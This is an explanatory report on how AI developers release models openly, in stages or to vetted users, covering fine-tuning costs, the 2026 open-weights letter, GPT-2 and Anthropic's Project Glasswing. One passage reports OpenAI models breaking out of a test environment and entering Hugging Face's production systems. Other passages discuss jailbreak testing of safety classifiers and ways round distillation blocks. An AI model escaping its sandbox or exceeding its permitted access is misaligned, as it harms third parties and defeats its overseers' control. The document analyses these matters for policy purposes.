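# Open, staged and restricted release of capable AI models, and whether open weights let users close the capability gap

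## What it means to release a model, and what control each kind of release leaves

A developer releases an AI model by letting people outside the organisation use it. Some developers publish the model as a file that anyone can download and alter. Others keep the file on their own machines and sell access through an app, or admit only customers they have checked. Some models are used only inside the company that trained them. This choice determines who can use a model, who can change it, and how much the developer can do if something goes wrong afterwards.

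Open publication of AI models used to be common. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of releases and found that this changed in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and published them in steps over nine months. After that, large companies tended to keep their strongest language models closed. The debate over whether they should has since reached governments. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned the US government against "premature restrictions" on downloadable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

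### Weights, and how training sets them

The file holds the model's weights. A modern language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process of correction, in which the network makes mistakes on its training data and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. By the end, the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has them, along with some code and enough computer chips, can run, copy and change the model.

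An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers.

Training happens in stages that differ enormously in cost. In pretraining, the network processes a vast body of text and other material for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen data or tasks, such as a large collection of X-ray images, and changes its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure rewards the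 good ones and penalises the bad. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

Few developers publish what each stage costs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, at an estimated total cost of $2.75 million. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the same work in chip-hours. The base model took 1,120,912 chip-hours, including one round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Turning the base into a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, took another 96,561, or about 9% as much, while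 turning it into an ordinary chat model took 7,128, well under 1%.

So changing a finished model usually takes far less computing than making one, and a person who downloads the weights doesn't have to repeat the first million chip-hours. Those figures cover only the final runs, however. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of all the chip-hours went on trials, failed runs and comparisons, and in every post-training stage the share was above 91%. A team that has to find its own recipe should therefore expect to use at least ten times the chip-hours of the final run, while a team that copies a published recipe can skip most of that. The amount of computing also depends on what the team wants to change. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 needed more than thirteen times the chip-hours of the chat version, mainly because reinforcement learning required the model to write out a very large number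 of long attempts.

Distillation is another way to transfer ability. A developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Some closed developers now try to detect and block distillation because it requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights.

### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person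 to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require raw data that the developer cannot lawfully or practically share. Bengio and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the data and place no restrictions on use.

Meta's Llama models fail on several counts, because Meta publishes the weights and the code for running the models but not the code for training them, and attaches a restrictive licence. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls such releases "open distribution". Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, released the data, the code, the training logs and the intermediate versions of the model, so a researcher can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to training documents, or return to an earlier stage and train it differently from there. Many open-weight releases don't let researchers go back to an earlier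 stage. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor to Olmo 3, without its base model, so anyone who wants to improve it has to start from the version that Alibaba had already post-trained.

These differences matter a great deal for science but much less for control, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues. A licence also does little to restrain a determined user. The paper cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

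### From internal use to public download

Solaiman arranged releases along a gradient with six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and later authors have added steps to it. The main options, with the controls that remain at each, are these:

| Release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Monitor, restrict, alter or delete the model at will |
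| Vetted access | Approved people send requests, sometimes with fewer filters | Check identities, monitor, filter, ban users, patch, withdraw |
| Public app or API | Any customer sends requests | Monitor, filter, ban users, patch, withdraw, usually knowing less about who is asking |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers train their own version on the developer's servers | All of the above, and also screen training data and retire customers' versions |
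| Gated download | Approved people hold a copy of the weights | Choose the first recipients and set licence terms |
| Public download | Anyone runs, alters and shares the weights | Offer a corrected version; ask hosting sites to remove the old one |
| Fully open | Anyone can also study the data and repeat the training | The same as for a public download |

Developers lose nearly all of these controls at one point on this list, when the weights leave their servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a red line there, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down.

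In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count more than 3 million downloads of that model a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better model and hoped that people switched.

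Vetted access lets a developer release the same model to different users with different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, an older and less capable model answers it. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. By November organisations could apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

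A developer can also withdraw a model completely, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to both of these models before later restoring it. Stanford HAI attributes the suspension to an export-control order from the US Commerce Department, and Landay regards it as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. The control that allows a developer to withdraw a dangerous model also allows a government to cut off people who depend on a useful one.

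Staged release is hard to place on a single scale because the level of access changes over time. A developer might begin with a few testers, open an API, and publish the weights some months later if it finds nothing alarming. This works only if the weights stay private until then. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Gated downloads carry the same risk, because any approved researcher can pass a copy to a colleague. Solaiman considers the gate unreliable as a technical barrier, but still some obstacle to spread. Weights that a developer never meant to publish could also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case by December 2025.

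Engineers have looked for a middle ground between an API and a download, so far without much success. In split deployment, part of the network runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, at least in small models, and the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times fewer than the larger Olmo 3 has.

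The developer keeps a little influence after a model is released for public download. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, can remove a model, which stops many casual misusers but not someone who looks harder, since other people will have kept copies. The developer can also supply a filter with the weights, but users can leave it switched off. Any protection meant to last has to be built into the weights themselves, and users can retrain those.

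### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers and on one's own

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the altered version, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore inspect the examples, monitor how people use the altered model, and end the customer's access. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

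Inspection can miss harmful training data that has been disguised, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such data among the unsolved problems of fine-tuning APIs. They also suggest that a developer planning to publish a model's weights could first let people fine-tune the model on its servers with few restrictions, and see what they make of it while the developer can still decide not to publish.

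Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights needs nobody's permission. They choose the data and the method, including methods that an API would not normally offer, such as merging two models or removing parts of one. The developer sees none of this. The modified model can be used indefinitely, and its maker can publish it so that others can build on the improved version. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. Many were presumably modified versions of a much smaller number of originals.

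The home user still needs hardware. The strongest open-weight models of summer 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, have more than two trillion weights each. At one byte per weight, just holding one of these models takes over two terabytes of memory, or at least 25 H100 chips, and training it takes more. Most people who use such a model will rent the machines or go through a hosting company. A host can monitor and filter use much as the original developer would have, but a customer who dislikes the host's rules can take the same weights to another host.

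### Two gaps

"Closing the gap" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. It can mean reducing how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a lag that Bengio and colleagues put at under a year. It can also mean reducing how far people without privileged access trail those who have it. Landay's complaint that a few firms decide who gets access, and at what price, is about the gap between people.

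The capability gap between models can change separately from the gap in what people can use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but a security researcher outside the approved group who asks about an exploit gets an older model's answer, while one inside it gets the full model's. Anthropic reports that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered this fallback, and that in those sessions the public version performed effectively as well as the restricted one. A closed developer can therefore narrow the gap between people considerably without publishing any weights. A two-trillion-weight download may bring open models level with closed ones and still do little for a person who cannot pay for the chips to run it. Those who hope that open weights will equalise access are counting on more capable open models to give more people access, which depends on money, hardware and skill as well as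 on the licence.

Fine-tuning bears on both gaps, and it makes the decision to release harder because users can make a model more capable after its release. A developer can test only the model it has. If it keeps the weights and customers later get more out of the model than the tests revealed, it can add a filter, close accounts or take the model down. If it publishes the weights, it has to judge in advance the models that strangers will build from its own.

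## The case for releasing weights openly

In July 2026, a Chinese model prompted a large part of the technology industry to argue publicly that developers should stay free to decide for themselves whether to release weights openly, and that the United States gains when they do.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. The company's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reported that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in the comparison. Earlier Chinese open-weight models had competed mostly on price, but K3 also competed on quality. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind comparisons preferred K3's front-end code, which builds the part of a website that visitors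 see, to that of every leading American model.

In 2025, officials in Washington had already considered a trade blacklist that would in effect have cut off American access to Chinese labs' models, and an order making American companies that host those models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation killed these plans, but that K3 revived them. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

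Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret, because on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amazon joined later, and Microsoft's copy of the letter lists about 270 organisations, not including Anthropic.

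Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a post on the company's website on 27 July why it had not signed the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. They disagreed about safety. Anthropic, the best-known holdout, was therefore closer to the signatories than the publicity suggested, and both sides mostly accept the economic arguments below.

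The administration settled its framework for reviewing advanced models in early August. The framework is voluntary and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The administration had not decided what to do about Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Cost, competition and control

Very few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, and paying a closed lab's top price for every small job is wasteful. With open weights, the signatories argue, a hospital or a factory can run a cheap specialised model for routine work and keep the expensive one for problems that need it. This matters most to small companies. Nearly 200 American startups wrote to the administration asking it not to block Chinese models, and one founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies instantly, as The Next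 Web reported. A July letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That figure comes from a single report and deserves some caution, but Cotton, who wants American models to win, attributes the shift to cost and flexibility, as the startups do.

The saving is smaller at the top of the range. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens (word fragments) of K3's output, which Axios placed near the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models. Rival hosts can in principle undercut Moonshot, since they all have the same weights. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers offered K3 through one marketplace on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's price. Prices may fall with time, but K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months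 to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This gives Moonshot some leverage over the companies best placed to undercut it.

The signatories expect competition to spread from models to cloud services, chips and applications. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of harnesses, the software around a model that feeds it files, runs its commands and turns it into a product. The argument is that a closed lab will build only a few harnesses, whereas anyone can build one for an open model. That is true, but outsiders also build products on closed models through an API. Open weights have the advantage of letting builders adjust the model to suit the harness and preventing the supplier from later raising the price or withdrawing the model.

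The argument about control is mainly that a provider cannot withdraw weights a user has already downloaded. The government order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market kept them offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have had no interruption. It can also keep its data on site. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) contrasts this technical protection with the "parchment guarantees" of privacy that a closed provider offers. A model small enough to run on a vehicle or a rescue drone still works when the network fails, and avoids the delay of sending each request to a data centre. These benefits are weaker for customers who rent K3 from a hosting company, since the host sees their data.

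### Research and outside inspection

An API returns a model's answers and little else. Scientists need the model's weights to study which internal calculations produced an answer, or what happens when one of them changes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". American replacements are scarce. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Researchers can see far more of how Olmo 3 was developed than how K3 was, but K3 has almost ninety times as many weights, and findings about a small model may not hold for a large one.

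The signatories go further and claim that openness may be one of the main routes to safe AI. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and when a whole economy depends on a few of them, one hidden fault affects everybody. If thousands of people can examine a model, some will find its faults and develop safeguards. The signatories cite open-source software as a precedent, since it runs most of the internet and strangers have inspected and repaired it for decades.

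The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can read source code and see the mistake, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Inspectors have to rely largely on testing how the model behaves, and they can do some of that through an API. Repairs are also less likely to be adopted. People who run open-source software install security updates because the old version leaves them exposed, but someone who wants a model's dangerous behaviour has good reason to keep the unrepaired copy. The letter's signatories admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and he doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

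A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. AI Frontiers argues that access to the weights lets an auditor or regulator examine a particular model before anyone relies on it and check, for instance, that it does not insert security vulnerabilities into the code it writes. This argument requires only that buyers need not rely on the seller's claims, not that a community of volunteers repairs anything.

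### Power in the hands of a few firms

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg centres his case for wide access to AI on power. If AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, he argues, whoever decides who may use it will have enormous influence over everyone else. A small group with that control will tend to favour itself, and history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will stay benevolent. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He argues that wide access creates a balance of power instead.

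Other supporters describe the same danger in economic and political terms. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies must automate their work with tools rented from a handful of companies. Brookings worries about regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to keep rivals out. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accuses the leading closed labs of already trying to do this.

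This argument supports open weights more directly than the one about competition does. Ten closed labs could compete fiercely on price and still all refuse the same customer or obey the same government order. A downloaded copy solves that problem, at least for people who can run it.

But publishing a model spreads the ability to use it much more than the ability to build the next one. Meta, for example, built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models and then, as Griffin and Wagner report, turned to proprietary models that it could charge for. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it intended to publish a version of the more powerful Muse Spark. People who rely on such releases still depend on a few firms' decisions, though they keep whatever they have already downloaded. Openness also does little to prevent the concentration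 of power that Amodei fears most, in which an authoritarian government trains the strongest model in secret and gives it only to its army and security services.

### Openness as the default

These benefits are not enough to decide what to do when a model might also be dangerous. AI Frontiers proposes that the law permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The strength of the evidence matters as well as the size of the feared harm, so a regulator who thinks a catastrophe is possible, but whose estimate is mostly guesswork, has not met this threshold.

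Two further claims support the rule. The first is that society has defences besides a developer's safeguards. However a model is released, banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix security holes, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers. The second is that cautious rules burden open developers more, even when the rules apply equally to everyone. For example, a law that makes developers liable for misuse is manageable for a company that can monitor its users, but close to prohibitive for an open developer that can't.

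Even with this rule, AI Frontiers would accept a legal duty for developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document the decision to publish. Amodei also wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. They disagree about what should happen when the results are unclear, in which case the AI Frontiers rule would let the developer publish.

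That position is hard to defend for a release nobody can undo. Convincing evidence of danger may arrive only after the weights have been in circulation for a year. Supporters can answer that withholding a model also does harm, and that nobody will ever measure the companies and discoveries that failed to appear. They are right, but wrongly restricting a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because governments can lift a restriction but cannot recall a download. The essay also relied on an August 2025 judgement that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". By July 2026 that was much harder to maintain, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems, as Axios reported. Those models were closed, so the incident counts equally against the assumption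 that keeping weights private keeps people safe.

### The argument that users can close the gap

Supporters also hope that open weights will let people without a frontier model catch up. The pieces of this argument are scattered through the letter and the AI Frontiers essay. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can improve published weights.
2. Improving a model is cheap compared with training one from scratch.
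3. Many users, working on many different problems, will find improvements that the developer did not.
4. Therefore, people without a frontier model can approach the frontier on their own tasks.

The three premises and the conclusion are all factual claims. Only the next step, inferring that developers ought to publish, depends on values.

The claim that anyone can improve an open model is accurate for small models, some of which run on a personal device. It is a stretch for K3, because Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips just to run it, without any further training. The claim would fail if the only models worth improving were that large, because only companies and well-funded laboratories could then improve them. It would also fail if licences forbade the useful changes. K3's licence does not forbid them, but it does restrict who may sell the result.

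The Olmo 3 cost figures are encouraging, at least for a team that already has a working recipe. The premise would be wrong if matching a closed model on some task required a large share of the original training cost. That could happen if the closed model's lead came mainly from pretraining, which fine-tuning cannot cheaply replace. Hardly any users would train a model from scratch, so fine-tuning has to be worth the trouble compared with the realistic alternative of renting a closed model.

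The claim about many users rests on local knowledge, since a law firm or a clinic understands better than an AI lab what a good answer looks like in its own field. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025 developers had shared 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and more than 38,000 of Mistral's. But a derivative is not necessarily an improvement. Some are compressed copies, such as the version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that Nvidia made to run faster, possibly at lower precision. A fair test would compare a sample of derivatives with the originals, and with the developer's next release, on the task each derivative was made for. If few did better than the original, the claim would be false, and if the next release overtook them within months, it would hold too briefly to matter.

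Users' improvements may not accumulate, either. The signatories tell businesses that open weights let them "own" the specialised abilities they develop, and businesses often keep the valuable things they own private. This doesn't affect the conclusion about people's own tasks, but it weakens the broader hope that thousands of users will together bring open models level with closed ones.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. The premises describe how open models improve, but the gap also depends on how fast closed models improve, and a closed lab can apply the same methods to a stronger base model. Only direct comparisons on particular tasks can show which models gain more. The premises also don't cover whether the task is harmless, so a critic of open release can accept all three and be more worried as a result.

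### Who profits, and who pays for the base model

Many of the signatories make money when open models spread, and *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes their interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and its large closed-lab customers are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Replit sells a coding service and does not train its own models, so open models lower its costs. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may mainly want to discourage the government from deciding which models a company can offer.

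The usual reply is that an argument can be sound whoever benefits from it, and that the other side has interests too. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever the aim. People with no chips or models to sell, such as Venkatasubramanian, make parts of the same case. These are fair answers, so readers should judge the arguments one by one. But the list of signatories is still weak evidence, because the letter commits nobody to publishing anything, and even OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing it. The profit motive also matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can check that downloaded weights let a company keep its data in-house, but the claim that openness will make AI safer is a prediction, and readers who accept it are relying on the judgement of companies that gain if people believe it.

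The cost of the base model is a more serious difficulty. Users can improve only what somebody has paid to train, and if developers stop publishing models near the frontier, users will be fine-tuning an ageing base while closed labs' models keep improving. AI Frontiers concedes that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build such models, and perhaps only those with another lucrative business will give them away, possibly not for long. Meta's turn towards proprietary models fits that description closely.

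Brookings replies that open developers can still earn money by hosting their models, adapting them for particular customers or selling agents that carry out whole tasks. Linux and Android show that free software can support very profitable businesses. So far, investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason, judging by Moonshot's licence, may be that a developer that gives away its weights has to stop larger hosts from collecting the revenue.

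Hedlin doubts that the market will solve this on its own, and wants the US government to commit in advance to paying any American developer that delivers an open-weight model meeting set standards of performance and safety. The payment would have to be tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to favour open models when they need to customise them, and closed labs to sell American open developers the right to train on closed models' outputs. Under that last proposal, open models would get part of their ability from closed ones, but only if the closed labs chose to sell.

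## The case for staged release and vetted access

People who favour releasing models in steps, or only to approved users, mostly accept that wide access does a lot of good. They think that a developer should learn more about a model before giving up control of it, and that some abilities should reach defenders before attackers. The best-known early attempt at staged release of a language model used one that now looks very weak.

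### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). OpenAI's own *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the time between releases was for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew, partly with outside researchers.

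A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from GPT-2 models of different sizes. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full model, since it was hardly more convincing than the 774-million version already in circulation. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It still published the model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

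*How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that the decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers, who could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. But withholding the weights kept the model from others only briefly. In August, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling built their own version, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model before it released the weights.

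The lack of visible misuse could mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely because other people had the full model months before OpenAI published it, though OpenAI admitted it could not be aware of every threat. The GPT-2 release is better evidence that a developer can carry out a staged release than that this one prevented harm.

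### Why waiting can be worth the cost

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they're published. If useful information is likely to arrive soon, waiting can make sense even when publishing looks slightly better on present evidence. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Developers sometimes discover a model's abilities late. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested the underlying model on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions can help people design gene therapies, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Anthropic could respond by keeping most biology requests away from Fable 5, but it could not have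 restricted copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

The Chinese company Z.ai had a similar surprise with its open-weight model GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another well-funded team with a good enough recipe could presumably have added similar abilities to GLM-5.2 itself. Waiting longer to publish GLM-5.2 would have helped only if Z.ai had used the time to try such training.

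A calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights today or test the model for three months first. It puts the chance that the model has an undiscovered dangerous ability at 5%, and the harm from publishing such a model at $10 billion. If the ability exists, three months of testing will reveal it 60% of the time, and the developer will then keep the weights private. The expected harm avoided by waiting is:

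0.05 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $300 million

On the cost side, suppose the download is worth $80 million a month to users, beyond what they already get from the developer's API, until a better model replaces it 18 months from now. Waiting three months costs them $240 million. There is also a 3% chance that the tests find a dangerous ability and users lose the remaining 15 months. This adds an expected cost of 0.03 × 15 × $80 million, or $36 million. The total expected cost is $276 million, which is $24 million less than the benefit of waiting.

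This margin is thin, and nobody really knows the numbers behind it. If the chance of a dangerous ability is 4% instead of 5%, the harm avoided falls to $240 million and the cost falls to about $269 million, so the developer should publish now. At 5%, the tests have to catch roughly 55% of dangerous abilities for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting is worth more if defenders spend the three months fixing software, because that reduces the harm even from abilities that the tests miss. It is worth less if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

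Delaying a release achieves little if nobody uses the time to test or repair anything, since most of the same harm happens later. The argument for delay also sets no limit on its length, because a developer can always hope to learn more. Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release, and thought that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes many weeks or months, and sometimes years. Supporters of a particular delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it and which result would stop the release.

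### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

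Anthropic gave defenders the model through Project Glasswing. The programme began with 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and fix serious flaws before attackers had a model that could find the same ones.

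The partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

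Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower rate for all reported findings, with 97 confirmed patches out of 1,596 across 281 projects. These figures were early, and Anthropic expected many more patches within the usual 90-day window. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies using a public Claude model in Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely in their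 own code. Early access seems to help most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it.

Outsiders have found these results hard to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and could not reconcile the entries with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. Some of the difference may be because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice. Mozilla's count is firmer evidence, since Mozilla fixed the flaws in its own browser.

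Even if all the figures are right, the advantage may not last. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, judged that Glasswing would gain time, but most likely only as a temporary lead for well-resourced organisations. Securing critical infrastructure could take years, whereas Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, many of them in areas that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

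### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. Anthropic instead gave access to a small group of users first and then to everyone else, with filters on the most dangerous uses.

The public release therefore depended on those filters. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, acknowledged the filters would also send some legitimate security requests to the older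 model. In biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of approved researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on. Vetting can therefore limit access to what a person's work requires.

A weakness in the arrangement is that Anthropic set the standard for release and decided when it had met it, while standing to earn money from the release. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The work may well have been nearly finished a week earlier, and outsiders had tried to break the filters.

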